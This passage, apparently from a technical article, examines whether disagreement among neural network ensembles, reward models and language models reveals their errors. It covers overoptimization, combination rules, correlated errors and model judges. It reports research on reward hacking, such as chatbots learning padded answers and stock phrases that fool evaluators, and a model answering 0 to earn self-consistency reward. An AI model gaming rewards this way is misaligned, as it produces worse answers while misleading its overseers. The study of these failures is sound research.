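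Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles whose members share most of their weights to reduce computation. Sixty-four fully separate networks trained at about an eighth of the speed of 64 that shared everything except the last layer. But the weight-sharing ensembles failed on the mazes with most settings. A similar kind of sharing occurs in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of world models, which predict how an environment will change. The three ensemble members receive their input through one frozen encoder, a network that turns images into features and no longer learns. If the encoder drops a detail, no member can use it or disagree about it. Models with learned encoders may behave differently, according to the paper.

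### When disagreement matches test error

The strongest evidence in favour of disagreement comes from a different use of it, estimating error rates without labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and counted how often they chose different classes for new images. Two networks with error rates of 30% could disagree on anywhere from none of the images to 60%, but in practice the disagreement was close to the error rate. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When they differed only in their training data, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

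Jiang and colleagues proved that if an ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two training runs disagree equals, on average, the error rate of a single run. For example, among images that 80% of training runs would label "cat" and 20% "dog", two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats, and a random run gets 20% of those wrong. The other 20% are dogs, and a random run gets 80% of those wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

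This result is consistent with the evidence of shared errors because it concerns the average over a whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues note that many images have more disagreement than error, many others have less, and the differences happen to cancel. An engineer can therefore estimate that about a third of a network's answers are wrong, but can't rely on disagreement to show which ones. The estimate also applies to a single network rather than to the ensemble, whose majority choice is wrong only 20% of the time in the example.

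The proof also assumes that the ensemble is calibrated, which excludes the dangerous case where all the runs confidently make the same mistake. If they all call foxes cats, the ensemble is not calibrated on foxes, and disagreement falls below the error rate. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement often still matched the error rate after moderate changes in the data. They tested networks pretrained on ImageNet by training them on one type of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and testing them on another. The match held approximately for most pairs but failed for three, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

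In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) tested the assumption that the ensemble is calibrated, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on familiar images, and was worse still on images from another source. These are the conditions in which engineers most need an estimate of the error. Kirsch and Gal call the argument circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. They did confirm that the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration doesn't fully explain this pattern.

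### Remedies

One way to make networks differ more is to give each a *randomized prior*, a second network with random weights that never change. Each ensemble member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Near the training examples, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one's output. Training doesn't require this on unfamiliar inputs, so the fixed networks' differences can restore disagreement there, provided the cancellation doesn't carry over. But someone has to choose the scale of the fixed outputs, and the result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* about the scale of the starting weights suggests that this choice matters a lot. Randomized priors also can't reveal an error in the examples, since every member learns to fit them.

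Varying the data captures some of the uncertainty that comes from having seen one set of examples and not another. But a dataset of the same size drawn at random with replacement contains only about 63% of the original examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such draws made their ensembles worse. Unlike redrawing the original photographs, using data from a different source can correct a gap like the missing boats in garages.

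Varying the architecture removes one reason for shared errors, but the networks still share their training data. Abe and colleagues built ensembles of networks with different architectures but similar accuracy, drawing on 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. These ensembles were no more robust on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on familiar ones would predict. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tests whether disagreement among yes-or-no classifiers with different architectures ranks errors better than total entropy does. It does not claim that disagreement is a calibrated probability of error.

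Recalibration leaves the networks' shared errors in place and rescales the ensemble's uncertainty to account for them. An engineer sets aside labelled data, compares the errors with the spread, and multiplies the spread by the factor that makes the predicted ranges contain the true value as often as they should. For ten networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2. For classification, the usual method is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

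This can correct for even a large shared error on familiar inputs, where none of the other remedies is reliable. On unfamiliar inputs the factor may be wrong. Suppose the shared part of the error doubles there and the private part doesn't change. The spread is still 0.45 and the recalibrated standard deviation is still 0.91, but the average now typically errs by 1.79, so a 95% range contains the truth only 68% of the time. The engineer can't detect this from the networks' outputs, but labelling about a hundred inputs from the new setting would reveal a shortfall that large.

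## Does disagreement between reward models reveal when they are wrong?

Labelling a hundred inputs can show that an ensemble is failing in a new setting, provided the setting doesn't change in the meantime. When engineers train a chatbot on human preferences, the setting does change, because they use one neural network to score the chatbot's answers and then adjust the chatbot to get higher scores. Its answers drift towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score higher than they should. Engineers have therefore tried scoring each answer with several networks and distrusting answers whose scores differ.

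### Learning a score from comparisons

A *reward model* is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

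P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. If one leads by 2 points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Engineers commonly use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, engineers change the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started.

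Either method tends to improve the answers at first. If engineers push the score further, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimize against a small model and check the result against the gold one.

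For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data, and cites later research that found the same rise and fall when chatbots learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

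### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k that k reward models give an answer:

- the mean, r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- the lowest member's score, min rᵢ
- the mean minus a penalty on the variance, r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The second and third rules are meant to be cautious. The second protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. The third lowers the score of any answer the members disagree on, and λ sets how much.

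Suppose five reward models have all learned to overrate long answers. They score three answers to one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| | Concise answer | Padded answer | Answer that fools one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 8.5 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.004 | 10.24 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lowest score | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
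| Mean minus penalty | 1.84 | 1.90 | −3.02 |

The mean selects the third answer because one absurdly high score outweighs four accurate ones. Both cautious rules reject that answer, as intended, but select the padded one. The five models' scores for the padded answer are close together because all five overrate it in the same way, while their scores for the concise answer vary more, with errors that average out to exactly the right value. Between the concise and padded answers alone, the mean correctly selects the concise one, but any penalty with λ above about 0.32 switches the choice to the padded one. If each model overrated the padded answer by another 0.2 points, all three rules would rank it above the concise one.

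### Putting the scores on one scale

The example assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing for every model. This isn't true of raw scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the preference data can't rule out such a shift, and each model can end up with its scores shifted by a different amount for each prompt.

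Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 103 and 102. The first model gives the lower score to both answers, so the second model has no effect on a rule that uses the lowest score. The variances are 2,601 and 2,450, which makes the first answer look more uncertain. If each model's scores are first centred on zero, they become −1 and 1 for the first model, and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. The variance is then 0.56 for both answers. Centring doesn't change how the answers rank by mean score, because it shifts both means by the same amount.

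*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Gao and colleagues instead shifted each reward model's scores after training so that the original chatbot's answers averaged zero. But one shift per model is not enough for the cautious rules, because the constants can differ from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need such a correction.

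### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hoped to use disagreement so that they would need fewer human labels. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and trained them all on people's comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they gave double weight to a random half of the comparisons and ignored the rest.

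In the first test, a program repeatedly chose one of 16 comparisons to learn from, until it had 4,096. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Two other selection methods, one of which also used the ensemble, were no better either. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues used ensembles to learn preferences about simulated robots and Atari games, and selecting by disagreement reduced the data needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

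The failure could have come from the disagreement itself or from how the program used it. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate the exact error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average probabilities were still well calibrated. An engineer could trust its average estimate that a person would choose one summary with 70% probability, but could learn little about the error in that estimate from how much the members disagreed.

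Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. They conjectured that making the members differ more would involve a trade-off, because staying close to the pretrained model also allows a reward model to learn from few comparisons.

### Large gains against a simulated truth

Coste and colleagues used ensembles with the same weakness. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, and differed only in the random initialization of the last layer and the order of the examples. Members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the ensemble. The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree.

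They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With 44-million-parameter ensemble members and clean labels, all three rules beat the average single reward model by up to about 30%. With flipped labels, the gain reached about 75%. Using the mean led to overoptimization with flipped labels, while using either of the two cautious rules did not, whether the labels were clean or flipped.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, avoiding overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which restricted training so much that the chatbot's final answers were noticeably worse.

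With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times during this training when the chatbot learned from the mean, but only about 20% when it learned from the mean minus a penalty. Without the penalty, the chatbot found answers that some members scored too highly, and the penalty largely prevented this.

### Why these results seem to conflict

The two teams built nearly the same kind of ensemble, yet one found disagreement almost useless and the other reported large gains. This is partly because an ensemble can improve the combined score even when its disagreement is uninformative. The plain mean ignores disagreement but shared in the 30% gain with clean labels, so that gain is mostly evidence for averaging. The evidence that disagreement itself helps comes from the tests in which the cautious rules beat the mean.

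A weak signal may have been enough in those tests. Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement ranks errors on ordinary summaries, where most errors are moderate. A search through 12,500 answers also finds rare ones that a single ensemble member badly overrates, like the third answer in the example, and the members disagree enormously about these. Such answers hardly affect a rank correlation, but they can determine which answer the search selects.

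The simulated labels also suited ensembles because their errors were random flips, whereas people's mistakes often push every model towards the same kind of answer. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier project in which a model learned to copy the opening sentences of an article, apparently because hurried raters had used copying as a sign of accuracy. Every member of an ensemble would learn this from the same raters, so averaging wouldn't remove it. But simulation can't be the whole explanation, because the test that produced the correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 also used a simulated truth.

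### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining using human comparisons. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They repeated this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. This let them build ensembles of five models that had different pretraining or that differed only in fine-tuning.

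On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they matched people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model chose the best of 64 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one only 26% of the time, and two with shared pretraining did so 43% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had reward models score each other's choices. An average summary scored 0.67. The summary a model chose as the best of 64 scored 2.88 according to that model, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 according to models with different pretraining. Scoring by models with different pretraining therefore revealed about twice as much overestimation. Even 2.35 may be too high, because all the models were trained on the same comparisons.

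The table shows how each kind of ensemble did when it used the mean, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate is how often the larger model scored the selected answer above an ordinary one, with n = 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The last two columns show the larger model's average score for outputs after reinforcement learning on summaries with the smallest reward models.

| | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue | Score, KL weight 0.1 | Score, KL weight 0.01 |
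|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% | −0.37 | −0.82 |

Using reward models with different pretraining helped most where optimization was strongest, but it did not prevent overoptimization, since all three scores fell when the KL penalty was weakened. With the largest reward models, the scores did not fall this way, and the two kinds of ensemble finished with nearly equal scores of 2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

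The cautious rules added little in these experiments. When the largest models with different pretraining chose the summaries, using their mean score gave a win rate of 90.0%, compared with 88.3% for the lowest score and 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the chatbots had learned to write. About half of the answers from chatbots trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Raters had not favored lists, which appeared about equally often in the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. When chatbots were trained to write good summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, and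 such summaries are harder to get wrong. Chatbots did these things whether they were trained on an ensemble of reward models or on one of its members. The members had extrapolated in the same direction, for the reasons that make separately trained networks alike in general, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

### What selection does to errors

Selecting answers by an ensemble's score picks out the ones that the ensemble overrates. An inflation forecast, by contrast, doesn't move the economy to wherever forecasters are most wrong.

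Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers has a variance of 1, and each of five reward models adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5 and a private error with a variance of 2. Quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero. The error of the mean score then has a variance of 0.5 + 2/5 = 0.9. Gao and colleagues show that when a score is the sum of true quality and independent normal error, quality and error contribute to the top-scoring answer's expected lead over the average in proportion to their variances. Here quality accounts for 1/1.9 of the lead, or 53%, and error for 47%.

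| Answers to choose from | Mean score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Overstatement | Average variance between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The mean score of a randomly chosen answer is right on average. The more answers there are to choose from, the more the mean score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring one, but the disagreement between the five scores stays the same. This is because, when errors are normally distributed, the differences between the scores carry no information about the error of their mean. A variance penalty would therefore only add noise to the choice.

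Disagreement therefore helps only if large errors in the mean tend to come with large differences between members, as when one model scores an answer much higher than the others do. The rise in variance that Coste and colleagues observed suggests that this happens in real ensembles. But once the penalty has removed those answers, most of the overrated answers that remain are overrated by every member, and adding members doesn't help with these. In the example, an infinite number of reward models would raise the true quality of the top-scoring of 100 answers from 1.8 to 2.0, and removing the shared error as well would raise it to 2.5.

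Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit that doesn't require normal errors of exactly this form. If the mean score's error has variance v and tails no fatter than a normal curve's, the mean score overstates the best of K answers by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With v = 0.9, the limit is 2.9 for 100 answers and 4.1 for 10,000. They also prove that, as with forecasters' best guesses, nobody can estimate the shared error from the scores alone.

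In this model, true quality always rises with more selection, but by less than the score. True quality falls only if errors grow as answers become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may infer that length always helps, and selection will then favor answers that are too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble gains members, a chatbot trained on it approaches the one that people would want, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, the chatbot instead approaches the one that is best according to their biased average.

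### Reward models with their own uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives only a single best guess of an answer's score. Since 2025 researchers have built many that output a full distribution of possible scores for each answer, so uncertainty can be estimated without relying on disagreement between models. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learns these distributions from ordinary comparisons between answers and penalises answers whose distributions overlap too much with others. A chatbot trained this way improved for more steps before its answers got worse, and it had the highest win rate of the methods tested.

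*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the reward model predict several quantiles. It uses the median as the score and recalibrates the width of the range on separate data. Like deep ensembles, the method is reliable only on familiar inputs, and according to the paper, chatbots inevitably move away from familiar answers as they train.

These distributions measure different things depending on how the model produces them. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a predicted distribution of scores captures aleatoric uncertainty, here the ambiguity in people's preferences, while a distribution over the reward model's weights captures epistemic uncertainty. If nine raters in ten prefer padded answers, a model that predicts a distribution of scores can correctly learn that there is little ambiguity, and it will then confidently but wrongly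 favor padded answers.

Models of the second kind often keep most of the network fixed and treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does this and also models ambiguity. The uncertainty grows for answers whose features rarely varied in the training comparisons, which an ensemble doesn't guarantee. But it covers only errors that different weights could explain. Suppose quality rises by one point per hundred words up to 200 words and then stops, and the training answers are all shorter than that. A simple model with length as its only feature, trained on five hundred comparisons between answers that differ by a hundred words, might estimate the slope as 1 point per hundred words, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would predict a quality of 10, give or take 1, for a 1,000-word answer whose true quality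 is 2.

Someone who has a full distribution still has to turn it into one score to optimize. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score:

r̃ = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the distribution of the reward r, and a smaller β means more caution. The three ensemble rules are special cases. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, r̃ is exactly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

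With β = 1, which matches λ = 0.5, the formula scores the answer that fools one model at 0.72. The variance penalty had scored it at −3.02, far below the lowest score any member gave it, which no distribution over those five scores could justify. But the formula still wrongly ranks the padded answer (1.90) above the concise one (1.85). Hahami and colleagues stress that the score is only as good as the distribution it uses. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71% if the scores are normally distributed. Reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members.

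### Tests on newer models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, two of them ensembles, on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the network fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. It found that the upper and lower limits each method put on its probabilities were reasonably calibrated. However, the tests used a fixed benchmark and nobody optimized a chatbot against the reward models, so the results don't show whether the limits would stay calibrated on answers a chatbot had learned to write to score well.

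In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did optimize a model against an ensemble, and a more varied one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Its reward was the probability a language model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

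They then used four evaluators from different model families, one of them the model in training, and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. This average is fairly cautious: three probabilities of 99% and one of 1% average to the equivalent of only 31%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. Different companies had pretrained these evaluators on different data, so they varied more than evaluators that differ only in random seed.

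A model rewarded only for agreement among its own answers can learn to give the same answer whether or not it is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward whenever its answer to a science question matched the majority of its own attempts. Late in training, it answered 0 to unrelated questions, sometimes just after working out the correct value, and received full reward because all its attempts ended in 0.

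Caution earlier in training may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used an ensemble of three Qwen3 reward models to study chatbots that first learn from a fixed set of comparisons and then continue training against a live score. It found that keeping a chatbot close to its starting point in the first stage can make overoptimization worse when the second stage leads to answers unlike any in the reward models' training data. This contradicts engineers' usual assumption that staying close makes the second stage safer.

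### Checks from outside the ensemble

One alternative is to penalise unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n selection, lowering each answer's score by a measure of how far the answer lies outside the reward model's familiar range. Such a penalty can catch a strange answer that every reward model scores highly, but it would miss the padded answer if raters had often seen padding and approved of it.

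Rentschler and Roberts got better results by showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the mathematics problems. Accuracy then stayed stable through the long training run. With correct answers on only 1% of the problems, it declined slightly but did not collapse. Unlike mathematics problems, though, most questions that people ask chatbots don't have answers that are easy to check.

When there are no known correct answers, engineers often use a stronger model to check a weaker one. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their ensembles with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with a general language model not trained on them. The language model detected more overoptimization, so the larger reward model had apparently learned some of the ensembles' mistakes.

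An imperfect check can also make the ensemble's error look larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that if the check's errors are independent of the ensemble's, they look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. In the earlier example, the error of the mean score has a variance of 0.9, but it would appear to be 1.4 when measured against a check whose own error has a variance of 0.5. Two checks solve this if their errors are also independent of each other. Subtracting each check from the ensemble's mean score gives two differences, and their covariance is the correct 0.9. But if the checks are similar language models whose errors have a covariance of 0.3, the result is 1.2, and the overestimate can't be detected from the data.

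## Is agreement between language models evidence that they are right?

A person who can't check a chatbot's answer can ask the same question again, or put it to another company's chatbot. If the answers match, that is some evidence that they are right, but often weaker evidence than it looks, because every answer may contain the same mistake. This is a bigger problem when all the answers come from one model.

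### Many answers from one model

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks one piece at random using those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The simplest way to use this variation is to sample many answers and keep the most common one, which is called majority voting or *self-consistency*.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of 11 samples is then right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is right 98% of the time. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct.

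Voting works for answers that are easy to match, such as numbers. For answers written as sentences, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of these groups. In the simplest version, which uses only group sizes, it is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.88 bits if seven mean one thing and three another, and 2.3 bits if there are five groups of two.

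Across 30 combinations of question sets and language models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. This is an AUROC of about 0.79, and guessing would score 0.5. Entropy based on wording instead of meaning scored 0.69.

The method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. But if a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, making the vote unanimous and the semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with such errors. Taking more samples doesn't either.

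*Probability Contracts* (2026) measured how much error this kind of check can miss, using events whose exact probabilities were known. Each language model gave each event's probability in two formats. If the two probabilities are 20 points apart, their errors must average at least 10 points, since the truth can't be close to both. This minimum accounted for only 11% to 52% of the actual error. One model was more consistent than another but less accurate. Its two probabilities were 6 points apart on average and off by 29 points, while the other model's were 19 points apart and off by 19.

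### The same mistake from different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different companies' models make different mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
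|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong options were picked at random | 13% | 33% |

In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these factors. On Helm, the regression implies a rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

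Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the résumé matched the job in 1,800 pairs. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings were again strongly correlated across models.

The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how alike the models are. It assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but many questions have one that is especially tempting, even to unrelated test-takers. When the answer key is wrong, two good models can also agree on the right answer and be counted as sharing an error. Neither explanation accounts for the effect of a shared developer or architecture.

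An example shows how much shared errors reduce the value of agreement. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 20% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, share of all questions | 3% | 12% |
| Chance that a matching answer is right | 94% | 83% |

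In the second case, finding that the models agree still raises the chance that their answer is correct from 70% to 83%. But one in 6 matching answers is wrong, while someone who assumed the models' errors were unrelated would expect one in 17.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity by how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce:

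similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. In the example it is 52%, and the models with shared errors agree on 72% of questions, so their similarity is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as nearly identical. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

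More recent models still agree with one another more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations with the reason the student was failing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters agreed on after discussion. But the labels were hard to assign, and the two human raters scored only about 0.59 with each other before that discussion, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the raters had first matched each other.

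### Models that grade other models

Engineers often use one language model, the judge, to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tried using a judge's own answers as the answer key. This method marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge had given the same one, so it inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It lowered the scores of more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

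Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the judge and the model it grades make similar mistakes.

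### When agreement is informative

Even so, a second model can catch errors that repeated sampling misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, on questions where one model's samples barely varied, other models disagreed with its wrong answers more than with its right ones. The difference was smaller on questions where its samples varied more.

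*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models can be better than the one chosen by a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. It also uses the share of the panel that agrees as a measure of confidence when deciding whether to give an answer. The method suits mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely reach the same one. On a four-option question, they will often pick the same wrong option by chance.

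The second model also has to be capable enough for its disagreement to be a useful sign of error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures disagreement by feeding one model's answer to another and using the second model's probabilities. This detected errors reliably in most tests, but the second model was at least as capable as the first in every pair. When the second model was only one percentage point more accurate on a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

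*Wrong Together* (2026) shows that the usefulness of disagreement also depends on which quantity the models estimate. Six language models simulated people's answers to questions. Disagreement between the models identified bad estimates of differences with an AUROC of 0.87, but bad estimates of absolute levels with an AUROC of only 0.71. Suppose every model overstates support for a policy by 10 points in two countries. Their agreement hides the error in both levels, but the error cancels when they estimate the difference between the countries. For five of the six models, the spread of a single model's samples predicted errors in its own estimates of differences with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58.

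### Averaging models' forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle with noise".

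That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because measuring every model's error against the same outcome raises it, as in deep ensembles. Suppose two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

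Averaging forecasts helps more when they differ more. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. This improvement equals the models' disagreement, as it does in a deep ensemble, so disagreement made up about 1% of the typical score of just over 0.5. Much of the rest may come from the unpredictability of football, which the models' probabilities can reflect even when the models agree.

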